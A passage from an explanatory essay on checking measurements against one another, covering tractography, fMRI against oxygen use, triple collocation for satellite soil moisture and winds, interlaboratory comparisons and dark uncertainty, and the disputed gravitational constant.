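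Measures of different traits can still correlate. Taller people tend to be heavier, so a tape measure and a scale should agree to some extent, and researchers should write down how much agreement they expect before they look at the data. Even allowing for such correlations, some tests clearly fail to measure something distinct. Robert Thorndike's 1936 data covered three parts of a test of "social intelligence" and three parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The social parts correlated with one another at 0.28 on average, but with alertness parts of a different type at 0.33. The social intelligence test largely measured general ability under a new name.

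### Tractography against injected tracers

In neuroscience, one of the two methods is often more direct than the other, which makes disagreement easier to interpret. To trace wiring in an animal's brain, anatomists inject a substance that neurons take up and carry along their fibres, then look for it in brain slices after the animal dies. This method follows the fibres themselves, whereas tractography infers their paths.

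In 2014 Cibu Thomas and colleagues compared several tractography methods with maps from earlier tracer studies in macaques. They scanned a brain after death, which allowed very long scans without movement and produced exceptionally good images. No method was accurate. Those that found the most true connections also reported the most false ones, and the best settings varied between pathways. The team concluded that better scanners would not remove the problem.

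*Validation of High-Resolution Tractography Against In Vivo Tracing* (2015), a comparison in the macaque visual system, found similar accuracy but drew a more hopeful conclusion because tracer studies also miss connections. In two separate sets of scans, tractography had found connections that the standard tracer-based atlas lacked, and newer tracer work partly confirmed that the atlas was incomplete. On this view, the measured accuracy is a lower limit, because some of tractography's apparent errors are errors in the atlas.

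That is a fair objection to calling tracers a gold standard, but it cannot explain most of the false connections. Tractography also produced dozens of them in the simulated brain of the ISMRM challenge, where the organisers knew every bundle. Tracer maps have also improved. *The nonhuman primate neuroimaging and neuroanatomy project* (2021) describes a set with injections at 51 places in the cortex. Researchers counted the labelled neurons to measure how strong each connection was, as well as whether it existed.

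Nobody can do this in living people, so researchers have to check human tractography against data from monkeys. *Bridging Histology and Tractography* (2026) made this comparison for short fibres in the front of the brain and found that tractography missed some connections and added implausible ones. Some of the mismatch could be a real difference between species, but the study attributes it mainly to tractography, partly because the signal is weak in the regions where tractography did worst.

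### Functional MRI against electrodes and oxygen use

Logothetis and colleagues' 2001 recordings from monkeys, which linked the fMRI signal to electrical activity, also show how hard it can be to get discriminant evidence. The slow voltages that reflect a region's input accounted for about 52 per cent of the variance in the fMRI signal, and the firing of nearby neurons for about 45 per cent. Both figures are good convergent evidence. They are close because input and firing usually rise and fall together, so the correlations alone are weak evidence of which one drives the blood supply. Conditions in which one changes without the other are more informative.

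Electrode recordings have been less helpful for interpreting falls in the fMRI signal. In many regions, especially those of the default mode network, the signal is weaker during a demanding task than at rest. Researchers often take this to mean that the neurons are less active. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026) cites recordings that link such falls to inhibition, but also suggestions that very large increases in activity, as in a seizure, can cause them.

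Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, compared the usual fMRI signal, known as BOLD, with an estimate of how much oxygen the tissue was using:

oxygen use = blood flow × share of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood

Forty volunteers completed number sequences in the scanner and, as a control task, judged whether a letter was a vowel. In about 40 per cent of the voxels where the BOLD signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This happened in 31 per cent of the voxels where the signal rose and 66 per cent of those where it fell.

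It is physically possible for the signal to fall when tissue becomes more active. The signal normally rises with activity because blood flow increases by about twice the percentage that oxygen use does. But if flow hardly rises, the tissue can extract more oxygen from the same blood. In a standard model, a 23 per cent rise in oxygen use with only a 5 per cent rise in flow makes the signal fall by 1.3 per cent.

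The two measures were not independent, because the team calculated the change in oxygen extraction from the BOLD signal itself. They did this because the oxygen estimates for single voxels were so noisy. A stronger signal implies less oxygen-poor blood, and therefore less extraction, so noise that makes the signal too high also makes the calculated oxygen use too low. Shared errors usually make instruments agree, but this one makes them disagree. Epp and colleagues got 40 per cent again in ten more volunteers with matched voxel sizes, which addresses the concern about misaligned images but not the problem of shared noise.

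Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed 38 of the 40 volunteers. Their main complaint was that Epp's team had classified each voxel by the direction of the group's typical change in oxygen use, without checking whether that change was distinguishable from zero. In a simulation by Huth, two signals that always truly moved together still appeared to disagree in about 40 per cent of voxels once the simulation included a moderate amount of noise. When Goltermann and colleagues required a statistically significant change in oxygen use, most voxels had no clear direction:

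| BOLD signal | Oxygen use moved the same way | Oxygen use moved the opposite way | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |
| All voxels | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |

In the reviews published with *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, one referee objected that a non-significant change is not evidence of no change. Oxygen use may really have stayed flat in many of those voxels, which would itself be a problem for the usual interpretation of fMRI. Another referee pointed out that the reanalysis calculated oxygen use differently from the original, which might have added noise.

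The reanalysis therefore removes the support for the figure of 40 per cent, but it does not establish that the two methods agree. A large difference between rises and falls in the BOLD signal also remains. Where the signal rose and the direction of oxygen use was clear, oxygen use nearly always rose too. Where the signal fell, rises in oxygen use outnumbered falls by more than eight to one. Epp's team had found the same imbalance in whole regions, using oxygen estimates that did not rely on the BOLD signal. Oxygen use rose significantly in four of the eight regions where the signal rose. It did not fall significantly in any of the nine regions where the signal fell, and it rose in two of them.

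Glucose consumption provides a third comparison. In *Task-evoked deactivations*, Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a radioactive tracer to measure it in 22 older adults while they thought of words beginning with three given letters. Consumption did not fall where the BOLD signal fell, and in ten regions it clearly rose.

Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of baseline. The BOLD analysis compared trials with the pauses of a few seconds between them, while the glucose analysis compared the task with a rest scan on a different day. If doing any task makes the whole brain more alert, only the glucose comparison includes that effect. When Blazey and colleagues divided each region's glucose uptake by the average for the whole brain, some of the expected falls reappeared. A region's glucose use can therefore rise above its resting level but by a smaller proportion than the whole-brain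 average, so "deactivated" could mean either a fall from the region's resting level or a fall relative to the whole brain.

Most electrical recordings in these regions show reduced activity, as Blazey and colleagues acknowledge, so the newer methods have not fully refuted the old interpretation. A rise in the BOLD signal is still reasonable evidence that a region is using more energy, but a fall is poor evidence that it is using less.

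### Agreement for the wrong reason

Even when a matrix has exactly the expected pattern of correlations, it doesn't show what causes the scores. For example, a music school might measure talent by an audition and by teachers' ratings, and find that the two correlate strongly with each other (convergent evidence) and weakly with scores in mathematics or sport (discriminant evidence). But both measures may mostly reflect how many years of lessons a child has had, rather than talent.

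Adding years of lessons to the matrix would expose this mistake, but only because someone had thought to include them. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, argue that to connect scores with a construct, researchers need a theory of what the construct is and how it produces the scores, as well as a method. This fits the view that a test is valid when the attribute it measures causes its scores, and it is a good reason not to treat the matrix as proof of validity.

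Campbell and Fiske asked for less than that. They thought researchers should have some confidence in their measures before testing theories with them, and they wanted the matrix to show which methods to replace and which concepts to define more precisely. To find out whether talent or lessons caused the scores, the school would have to change one of them, for instance by giving free lessons to randomly chosen children and measuring how much their talent scores rose.

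## Calculating each instrument's error from three that disagree

Comparing two instruments of different kinds shows how much they disagree, but not how much of the disagreement comes from each. Suppose two thermometers hang by the same window, and over a month the difference between their readings has a variance of 5. If their errors are unrelated, the variances of the two errors add up to 5. They could be 1 and 4, or 4 and 1, and another month of readings would not show how the total is divided.

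With a third thermometer, we can calculate the error of each. Suppose the differences have a variance of 3 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 5 between B and C. Adding the two figures that involve A gives 7, which counts A's error variance twice and the other two once each. Subtracting the 5 for B and C leaves 2, so A's error variance is 1. B's is then 2 and C's is 3. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012) point out in *Triple collocation* that the best instrument is the one left out of the pair that agrees worst.

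### Atomic clocks

In 1974 Gray and Allan, in *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, applied the thermometer calculation to atomic clocks, which laboratories can only check against one another. Physicists now call it the *three-cornered hat*:

error variance of A = ½ × (variance of A − B + variance of A − C − variance of B − C)

Gray and Allan tested the formula on eight simulated clocks whose true noise they knew. Over a day, one clock was about ten times steadier than the other seven. They applied the formula to each of the 21 trios that included this clock and took a weighted average of the results. The average came very close to the clock's true noise, even though they had compared it only with less steady clocks.

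Noisier companion clocks make the answer less certain, because their noise cancels only over many readings. If the clock being measured is very steady and there are too few readings, the formula can even give a negative variance, which is impossible for a true variance. Gray and Allan treat this as a reminder that the result is only an estimate. Researchers have since applied the method to atmospheric data, and *The three-cornered hat method for estimating error variances* examines how sample size and outliers limit its accuracy in that use.

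### Triple collocation

The three-cornered hat assumes that all three instruments respond equally strongly to a change in the true value. That is reasonable for clocks but often false for other instruments. The meteorologist Ad Stoffelen faced this problem with estimates of wind at sea, which come from buoys, forecast models, and satellite radars called scatterometers that infer the wind from ripples on the water.

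Researchers often treated the buoys as the truth. Stoffelen (1998), in *Scatterometry*, showed that this can make an unbiased satellite appear biased. Suppose the true eastward component of the wind averages zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, and the buoys' random errors have a standard deviation of 2. Strong winds are rarer than moderate ones, so a buoy reading of 10 is more often too high than too low. By Stoffelen's formula, the true wind averages 10 × 25/(25 + 4), or 8.6, when a buoy reads 10. A perfect satellite would therefore seem to read 1.4 metres per second too low.

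Stoffelen's solution, *triple collocation*, uses three instruments' readings of the same thing at the same place and time. Each instrument has its own sensitivity a, constant error b and random error e, so instrument 1 reads

x₁ = a₁T + b₁ + e₁

where T is the unknown truth, and the other two follow the same pattern. After many occasions, one can calculate the variance of each instrument's readings (Q₁₁ for instrument 1) and the covariance of each pair (Q₁₂ for instruments 1 and 2). A covariance is the average product of two readings' departures from their own averages, so it is large when they rise and fall together. The constant errors drop out at this point, because they shift a reading and its average equally.

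Now assume that the random errors are unrelated to the truth and to one another. Two instruments then rise and fall together only because the truth does. If V is the variance of the truth,

Q₁₂ = a₁a₂V

Q₁₃ = a₁a₃V

Q₂₃ = a₂a₃V

Multiplying Q₁₂ by Q₁₃ and dividing by Q₂₃ cancels everything that belongs to instruments 2 and 3:

Q₁₂ × Q₁₃ / Q₂₃ = a₁²V

This is the part of instrument 1's variance that comes from the truth. The rest must be error:

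error variance of instrument 1 = Q₁₁ − Q₁₂ × Q₁₃ / Q₂₃

Suppose the truth has a variance of 4, all three sensitivities are 1, and the error variances are 1, 2 and 3. The readings then have variances of 5, 6 and 7, and every covariance is 4. Using only these variances and covariances of the readings, the formula gives an error variance of 5 − 4 × 4/4 = 1 for instrument 1, and 2 and 3 for the others.

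The derivation also assumes that each instrument responds linearly to the true value. *Nonparametric triple collocation* drops that assumption and finds that the data then give only bounds on the errors.

Stoffelen applied the method to winds from March 1995, using 40,091 matched sets of readings that included only 1,465 independent buoy measurements. For the part of the wind along the satellite's track, the errors had standard deviations of 2.02 metres per second for the buoys, 1.89 for the satellite and 1.11 for the forecast model. Most of the buoys' error arose because a buoy measures the wind at one point, whereas the target was the wind over the smallest area the model could resolve. Stoffelen estimated the buoys' error in measuring the wind at their own locations as 1.41 metres per second.

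### When two instruments share an error

In the earlier example, the instruments had error variances of 1, 2 and 3. If the errors of instruments 1 and 2 also have a covariance of 1, perhaps because both misread in fog, the covariance of their readings rises from 4 to 5. The other covariances and the variances of the readings stay the same.

| Instrument | True error variance | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 1 and 2 share an error |
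|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 − 5 × 4/4 = 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 − 5 × 4/4 = 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 − 4 × 4/5 = 3.8 |

Instrument 1 appears to have no error because the formula treats whatever instruments 1 and 2 have in common as truth, including their shared error, and attributes that error to instrument 3. Anyone who used these figures to decide which instrument to trust would rely even more on the two that share the fault.

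The method's assumptions cannot be tested with the three instruments' readings alone. The readings give six numbers (three variances and three covariances), and the method uses all six to find six unknowns: the variance of the truth, two relative sensitivities and three errors. A negative variance would be a warning, but it might only mean that there are too few readings.

Two instruments may also both detect real variation that the third is too coarse to resolve. Buoys and scatterometers, for example, both pick up variations in the wind on scales too small for a forecast model to resolve. If the measurand is the wind averaged over a large area, these variations count as a shared error, and Stoffelen had to estimate their magnitude from another study and subtract it. If the measurand is the wind on a finer scale, the variations are part of the truth, and the model's failure to resolve them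 is an error.

### Soil moisture across a satellite footprint

The method suits satellite measurements of soil moisture because a buried probe is a poor reference for a footprint tens of kilometres wide. NASA's SMAP and the European Space Agency's SMOS estimate soil moisture from microwaves the ground emits, and most of their footprints contain one or two probes, if any.

If the errors are independent, the mean squared difference between satellite and probe is the sum of their mean squared errors, where the probe's error is the difference between its reading and the average for the whole area. Suppose the satellite is typically wrong by 0.03 cubic metres of water per cubic metre of soil, and the probe by 0.04. The typical difference between them is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. SMAP's accuracy target is 0.04, so this satellite would meet the target but appear to miss it because of the probe's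 error.

In *Estimating Spatial Sampling Errors in Coarse-Scale Soil Moisture Estimates* (2010), Miralles, Crow and Cosh tested whether triple collocation could estimate the probe's part of this difference. They used four American watersheds, in Georgia, Oklahoma, Idaho and Arizona, each with 20 or more probes, whose average closely approximated the true soil moisture. They then treated different probes in turn as if each were the only one, combining its readings with estimates from a satellite and a computer model of the soil to calculate its error. The results were within about 0.006 of the errors calculated from the full networks, with almost no bias.

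The model did not need to be accurate. When Miralles and colleagues replaced it with a crude formula that added each day's rain to 85 per cent of the previous day's figure, the typical discrepancy rose only to about 0.008. This makes sense, because a noisy third instrument does little harm as long as its errors are independent of the other two instruments' errors.

*Error characterisation of global active and passive microwave soil moisture datasets* (Dorigo, Scipal and colleagues, 2010) applied the method to most of the world's land. It compared ASCAT, a radar on a European weather satellite, with AMSR-E, a microwave sensor on a NASA satellite, and ERA-Interim, a weather model. The average errors were 0.017 for ASCAT, 0.019 for AMSR-E and 0.018 for ERA-Interim. ASCAT had smaller errors than AMSR-E where vegetation was moderate or dense, and AMSR-E had smaller errors in very dry places, where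 loose sand and dunes disturb the radar. These patterns fit what is known about the sensors, which is some reason to believe the estimates.

The size of each error depends on the scale used to express it. On AMSR-E's scale instead of ERA-Interim's, the errors of ASCAT and AMSR-E rose to 0.050 and 0.054. The same errors look smaller on ERA-Interim's scale because its soil moisture values vary over a much narrower range.

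As a check, Dorigo and colleagues replaced ERA-Interim with another model. ASCAT's average error changed from 0.050 to 0.053 and AMSR-E's from 0.054 to 0.053. These small changes are reassuring about the models, but both satellites stayed in the trio, so replacing the model would not have removed an error that they shared.

### Testing the assumptions with more data

Yilmaz and Crow (2014), in *Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis*, examined the method's assumptions at four heavily instrumented watersheds, using a radar product, a passive microwave product and a soil model. Some errors were related to the true soil moisture and some to one another, and together these relationships made up a significant fraction of the products' total variance. The errors that products shared had the larger effect, and because of them triple collocation generally made the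 products look more accurate than they were. The same happens in the worked example, where the three true error variances add up to 6 but the estimates add up to 4.8.

This result is less favourable than that of Miralles and colleagues, possibly because their trios contained a buried probe and only one satellite. A probe shares few sources of error with a satellite, whereas the same vegetation may cause errors in two satellites' measurements.

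Adding a fourth instrument can reveal some shared errors. Suppose instrument 4 also has a sensitivity of 1 and shares no errors with the others, so its covariance with each of them is 4. Calculating instrument 1's error using instruments 2 and 3 still gives zero, but using instruments 3 and 4 gives the correct value of 1. This disagreement means at least one assumption must be false.

Even with four instruments, the covariances do not show which pair shares an error. An error shared by instruments 1 and 2 would produce the same pattern as one shared by instruments 3 and 4, so someone has to judge from knowledge of the instruments which pair is more likely to share it.

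Chen, Crow and colleagues, in *Global-scale Evaluation of SMAP, SMOS and ASCAT Soil Moisture Products*, used this approach to check a comparison of three satellites. They first combined SMAP or SMOS with ASCAT and a soil model from the European weather centre ECMWF, using two years of data. Instead of error variances, they reported each satellite's estimated correlation with the unknown truth:

R₁ = √(Q₁₂ × Q₁₃ / (Q₁₁ × Q₂₃))

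The global average scores were 0.76 for SMAP, 0.66 for SMOS and 0.63 for ASCAT. At sites with a ground sensor, Chen and colleagues then added the sensor's readings as a fourth data set and allowed the errors of the two satellites in each combination to be correlated. The median error correlation was 0.19 for SMAP and ASCAT and 0.15 for SMOS and ASCAT. Ignoring these correlations had raised the scores at those sites by an average of 0.06 for SMAP, 0.05 for SMOS, and 0.07 or 0.12 for ASCAT, depending on which satellite it was paired with. The scores were therefore too high, but the correlated errors did not explain SMAP's lead, because they had raised ASCAT's scores by at least as much.

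Chen and colleagues assumed that only the satellites shared errors. That is doubtful, because the software that turns SMOS's signals into soil moisture uses temperature forecasts from ECMWF, which also supplied the soil model. When they tried a NASA model instead, the gaps between the satellites stayed about the same, but NASA's model has a similar link to SMAP, so neither choice was fully independent. The team also had to leave out places where the products' readings moved in opposite directions, because the formula cannot handle them. At least one product is probably inaccurate in those places, so the global averages may make all three look more accurate than they are.

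Links of this kind are common in satellite data. Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, describe links among three satellites and a weather model that all provide ocean wind data. The model takes in data from two of the satellites, and the makers of the third satellite's wind product used the model to develop it. In one of their simulations, the estimates became unreliable once the correlation between two systems' errors passed about 30 per cent.

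Such error correlations are hard to measure in real data. Balasubramaniam and Ruf subtracted the weather model's winds from each satellite's and correlated the differences. But both differences then contain the model's own error, so they would be correlated even if the satellites' errors were unrelated. If the model and both satellites had independent errors of equal size, the correlation would be 0.5. The correlations did change when they used ASCAT as the reference instead.

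A common alternative is to repeat the calculation with different trios and see whether the answers agree. McCormick (2026), in *Triple collocation validates CONUS-wide evapotranspiration inferred from atmospheric conditions*, did this for estimates of the water that soil and plants release into the air across the United States. One referee, Alexander Gruber, asked how small the differences between trios had to be to support the assumptions. Regnault faced the same question when his air thermometers differed by 0.29 degrees. It has no general answer. A better check is to compare the estimated errors with dense ground measurements where these exist. Wu (2023) did this around the world and found the method less informative over cropland than over other land.

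With still more instruments, researchers can allow for more shared errors. Vogelzang and Stoffelen extend the equations to any number of systems in *Quadruple collocation analysis of in-situ, scatterometer, and NWP winds*. But each new system helps only if it has errors of its own, and a second scatterometer of the same design may mostly share the errors of the first.

### Personality ratings and medical tests

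Psychologists use the same algebra under another name, a *one-factor model with three indicators*. A third measure can resolve Schimmack's example, in which self-ratings and friends' ratings correlated at 0.4 and either could have been the better measure. Suppose researchers add a behavioural test, which correlates at 0.48 with the self-ratings and 0.30 with the friends' ratings. The self-ratings' correlation with the trait is then

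√(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30) = 0.8

and the same formula gives 0.5 for the friends' ratings and 0.6 for the test. This is Chen's formula with correlations in place of covariances, and it has the same weakness. If the third measure were another questionnaire that people filled in about themselves, the two questionnaires would share any self-flattery. Both would look better than they are, and the friends would look like poor judges.

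Medical tests often give only a yes or a no, so the equations differ, but we can still count the unknowns. Suppose doctors give everyone in a town two tests for an infection and cannot be certain who is infected. They want to know five things: how common the infection is, how often each test detects it, and how often each test correctly clears a healthy person. The results supply only three independent numbers, because people fall into four groups (positive on both tests, on neither, on only the first, or on only the second) whose shares must add up to 100 per cent.

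In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that testing a second town can make up the shortfall. The second town supplies three more numbers but adds only one unknown, its own infection rate, provided that the tests work equally well in both towns. That makes six numbers for six unknowns. The towns must have different infection rates, because otherwise the second gives the same equations as the first. Doctors must also assume that the tests do better than guessing, since the equations have another solution with "infected" and "healthy" swapped.

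Hui and Walter's method also requires that the two tests miss infected people independently and give false alarms in healthy people independently. Two tests that both look for antibodies will tend to miss the same recently infected patients, who have not made any yet. The calculation may count these patients as healthy and so overestimate both tests' sensitivity. If doctors added a third test that detected the virus itself, the calculation could treat its correct positive results in these patients as false alarms.

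### What all three instruments get wrong

None of these methods can find a bias that all the instruments share. If three soil moisture products all read 0.05 too wet, subtracting each product's average removes that error before the calculation starts. If all three exaggerate every change by 20 per cent, the formula counts the excess as real variation in soil moisture.

The method also cannot detect a shared error that varies. If the same random error, with a variance of 1, is added to all three instruments in the worked example, their true error variances rise to 2, 3 and 4, their readings' variances rise to 6, 7 and 8, and every covariance rises to 5. For instrument 1 the formula gives 6 − 5 × 5/5 = 1, and for the others it gives 2 and 3, the same as before. A fourth instrument with the same error would not reveal it. Several tools for reading an AI model's internals would have the same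 problem if one flaw affected them all.

To make the assumptions more plausible, soil moisture studies usually analyse departures from a seasonal or monthly average instead of the readings themselves, as Miralles, Dorigo and Chen all did. This also removes seasonal bias from the error estimate, so a satellite that detects every rainstorm but reads far too dry all winter can score well. That bias may not matter to a weather forecaster who rescales the readings to fit a model anyway, but it matters to a farmer deciding whether to irrigate. Finding it requires a reference from outside the trio, such as a dense network of probes checked against soil samples weighed before and after drying.

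## Round-robin tests between laboratories and between analysis teams

Triple collocation needs many matched readings, but a laboratory that spends years on one measurement has only a single result. It can still estimate how far wrong that result might be. A *round-robin test*, in which several laboratories independently measure the same object or several teams analyse the same data, checks such estimates. If two bakers weigh the same sealed tin at 1,000 and 1,050 grams, and each claims to be right within 5 grams, at least one of them has underestimated the possible error.

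### How national laboratories compare their standards

National measurement institutes run the strictest round-robins, which they call *key comparisons*. Under a 1999 agreement, countries accept one another's calibration certificates, and the comparisons supply evidence that this is justified. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sets out the procedure in *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021).

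One institute, the pilot, first writes a protocol. It lists the main sources of uncertainty that every participant must evaluate and sets the method for calculating a reference value, so nobody can choose the method after seeing which laboratories it favours. The participants then pass round a stable object, such as a mass standard, normally for no more than eighteen months. Each laboratory measures the object in its usual way, since that is what the comparison tests, and sends the result to the pilot within six weeks. The pilot leaves out any value that comes without a complete uncertainty budget.

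At this stage no participant has seen the others' results. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks that laboratory to check its arithmetic but does not reveal the anomaly's size or direction. If the laboratory finds no error, the result stands. A laboratory also cannot withdraw its result later unless the fault lay elsewhere, for instance because the travelling object had drifted. Without this rule, laboratories with poor results could leave, and the remaining results would make the field seem more consistent than it is.

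The pilot then calculates the reference value, often a weighted mean of the results, and publishes each laboratory's deviation from it with a 95 per cent uncertainty. BIPM considers the reference value a close approximation of the true value. That is reasonable unless the laboratories share an error, which would shift the reference value too and so not show up in any deviation. Sometimes a committee decides that no reference value is appropriate and, according to BIPM, reports only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

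Ordinary testing laboratories take part in a simpler version called proficiency testing. An organiser sends out samples and scores the answers, usually in one of two ways:

z = (result − reference) / spread the organiser considers acceptable

Eₙ = (result − reference) / √(U² + U_ref²)

Here U and U_ref are the 95 per cent uncertainties of the result and the reference. A z between −2 and 2 normally counts as satisfactory, and so does an Eₙ between −1 and 1. Suppose the reference is 10.0 with a U_ref of 0.1, and a laboratory reports 10.6 with a U of 0.2. Its Eₙ is 2.7, a clear failure. If it had claimed a U of 0.8, the same result would have scored 0.7 and passed. Eₙ therefore shows whether a laboratory's error is consistent with its stated uncertainty, while z shows whether the error is small enough for the result to be useful.

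### Three results that disagree

Suppose three laboratories measure one object and report 10.0, 10.1 and 10.6, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.1. The mean is 10.23. To see whether the spread fits the stated uncertainties, divide each result's distance from the mean by its uncertainty, square it, and add up the squares:

χ² = (−0.233/0.1)² + (−0.133/0.1)² + (0.367/0.1)² = 20.7

If the uncertainties were right, this chi-squared would on average equal the number of degrees of freedom. That number is 2, because there are three results and the mean uses up one. With normally distributed errors, the chance of a value as high as 20.7 is about one in 30,000. The *Birge ratio*, which the American physicist Raymond Birge proposed in 1932, expresses the excess as a single factor:

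R = √(χ² / degrees of freedom) = √(20.7/2) = 3.2

The results scatter about 3.2 times as widely as their stated uncertainties predict. Unless the laboratories measured different things, those uncertainties must be incomplete. The missing part is called *dark uncertainty*. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) credits the name to Thompson and Ellison. Laboratories can detect dark uncertainty only by comparing independent results.

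Someone who needs a single value can multiply each uncertainty by 3.2, which leaves the mean at 10.23 and raises its uncertainty from 0.06 to 0.19. Another way is to add a common dark term, τ, to each uncertainty in quadrature. The variance of the three results is 0.103 and the stated errors account for 0.01 of it, so τ is √0.093, or 0.31. Each total uncertainty is then 0.32, the same as in the first method.

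The two methods give different means when the laboratories claim different uncertainties. Suppose the laboratory that reported 10.6 had claimed an uncertainty of 0.05 instead of 0.1. A weighted mean would give its result four times the weight of each of the others, raising the mean to 10.42. Multiplying all the uncertainties by one factor leaves the weights, and so the mean, unchanged. Adding a dark term of about 0.36 to each uncertainty makes the weights nearly equal and brings the mean back to 10.24, so the laboratory's smaller claimed uncertainty has little effect.

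Adding a dark uncertainty term is usually safer than multiplying the stated uncertainties by a common factor. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) compared the two methods on simulated data and found that the additive model still estimated the mean well when errors were multiplicative, whereas the multiplier gave unreliable answers when errors were additive. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) used both methods and warns that the multiplier can bias the mean when the extra scatter is large. But it also notes that additive models assume the dark term affects every measurement equally and that no unknown bias remains.

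Nothing in the numbers shows that the outlier, 10.6, is the wrong result. Dropping it would leave two results that agree, with a mean of 10.05 and an uncertainty of 0.07. *Interlaboratory comparison of particle filtration efficiency testing equipment* (2024) kept discrepant laboratories in its analysis because leaving them out would understate the dark uncertainty. Even with every result included, the estimate of dark uncertainty may be too small, because the methods may share errors. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), on measurements for making computer chips, treats it as a lower bound for this reason.

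Both choices leave the fault where it was. Only finding the cause removes it, which can take decades.

### The gravitational constant

The constant G determines how strongly two masses attract each other. Physicists usually measure it with a torsion balance, in which heavy masses pull on lighter ones hung from a thin fibre or strip, twisting it. The attraction between laboratory-sized objects is so weak that very slight disturbances affect the measurement.

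CODATA, the committee that recommends values for physical constants, uses 16 results for the gravitational constant, published between 1982 and 2019. They range from 6.67191 × 10⁻¹¹ to 6.67559 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates a chi-squared of 195.7 on 15 degrees of freedom and a Birge ratio of 3.6, a little worse than in the three-laboratory example.

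CODATA responds by multiplying every uncertainty by 3.9, the factor that brings each result within two of its widened uncertainties of the mean (*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, 2024). Before the widening, a 2014 BIPM result lay 7.75 of its own uncertainties above the mean, and one from the JILA institute in Colorado lay 6.8 below. The recommended value is 6.67430, with an uncertainty of 0.00015. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), the committee had earlier needed a larger factor, 14, for the 11 results it then had.

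Merkatas and colleagues object that the rule behind the factor of 3.9 is too strict. Even if 16 results all have correct uncertainties, there is a 53 per cent chance that at least one will lie more than two uncertainties from the mean. They also object to the multiplier because it leaves four of the results with almost no influence. A standard additive model gives 6.67399 for G. Their own model, which assigns more dark uncertainty to results far from the rest, gives 6.67408. The choice of statistics can therefore change the estimate of G by about 0.0003, twice CODATA's stated uncertainty.

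Their model is attractive if most of the laboratories are roughly right, but if the central group shares an error, the model gives the least weight to any laboratory that avoided it.

The search for causes has turned up some clear mistakes. A Chinese group's 1999 result did not account for the gravitational effect of the air displaced by the masses or for the masses' uneven density. Correcting for both moved the result from 6.6699 to 6.6723, a shift of more than three times the uncertainty first stated. The BIPM team had applied one density correction twice, and the JILA team had miscalculated two effects of a rotating weight. All three groups corrected their results, but the disagreement remained.

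An outlier can also be wrong. BIPM slides on the history of G show that CODATA raised its relative uncertainty from 128 parts per million in 1986 to 1,500 in 1998, then lowered it to 150 in 2002. It raised the uncertainty largely because a careful German experiment had given a value about 0.6 per cent too high. Physicists later found a fault in that experiment.

The BIPM results were harder to dismiss. In 2001 its physicists measured G in two ways with one balance. In one, they let the balance twist and measured the angle. In the other, they applied a voltage to stop it twisting and calculated the force from the voltage. Physics Today's *Another close look at “big G”* (2013) reports that the two results agreed but were notably higher than the previous best value. BIPM then built a second balance, which also gave a high result. *Measurement of Newton's gravitational constant with the BIPM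 torsion balance* reports that in 2016 BIPM shipped the second balance to NIST, the American standards institute, so that other people could repeat the measurement without knowing what value they were getting.

According to NIST, Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French one. A colleague therefore altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret number and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but held back after noticing an overlooked effect of air pressure. He opened it in July 2024 during a conference talk. The final value, published in April 2026, is 6.67387, which is 0.0235 per cent below the French result. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* notes that it is closer to CODATA's value than the French result is.

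*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G. The replication makes it unlikely that the balance's basic design forces a high answer. The result changed because something differed between Sèvres and Maryland, perhaps a modified part, the surroundings or the analysis, but nobody has shown what. Researchers had already considered stray magnetic fields near the French experiments and judged them an unlikely cause.

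The NIST measurements also disagree among themselves. The team used two sets of source masses, copper and sapphire, and measured with both of BIPM's methods. Its announcement calls the copper and sapphire results virtually identical, but the four values that Kumar reproduces from the full paper do not bear this out:

| Source masses | Voltage holds the balance still | Balance free to twist |
|---|---|---|
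| Copper | 6.673642 (23 parts per million) | 6.674021 (30) |
| Sapphire | 6.672637 (38) | 6.673636 (94) |

The figures in brackets are the stated uncertainties. With the balance held still, the results for copper and sapphire differ by about 150 parts per million. After allowing for errors shared by the four values, Kumar finds that they scatter 2.9 times as widely as expected, which is close to the factor for the historical results.

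In Kumar's analysis, the free balance always measured a slightly larger twisting force than the held one, and the difference was about 1.9 piconewton metres whether the masses were copper or sapphire. Sapphire is lighter and pulls less than half as hard, so a constant error of that size shifts G by 61 parts per million with copper and 137 with sapphire. An error proportional to the force fits the data much worse. Physicists could test this by moving the masses further apart, because a constant error would then grow as a share of the force, while a proportional one would stay the same. A thermal effect of the remaining gas is about the right size to cause the offset, but no published work predicts its direction. The offset also would not explain the whole gap between the copper and sapphire results.

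### The brightness of the Sun

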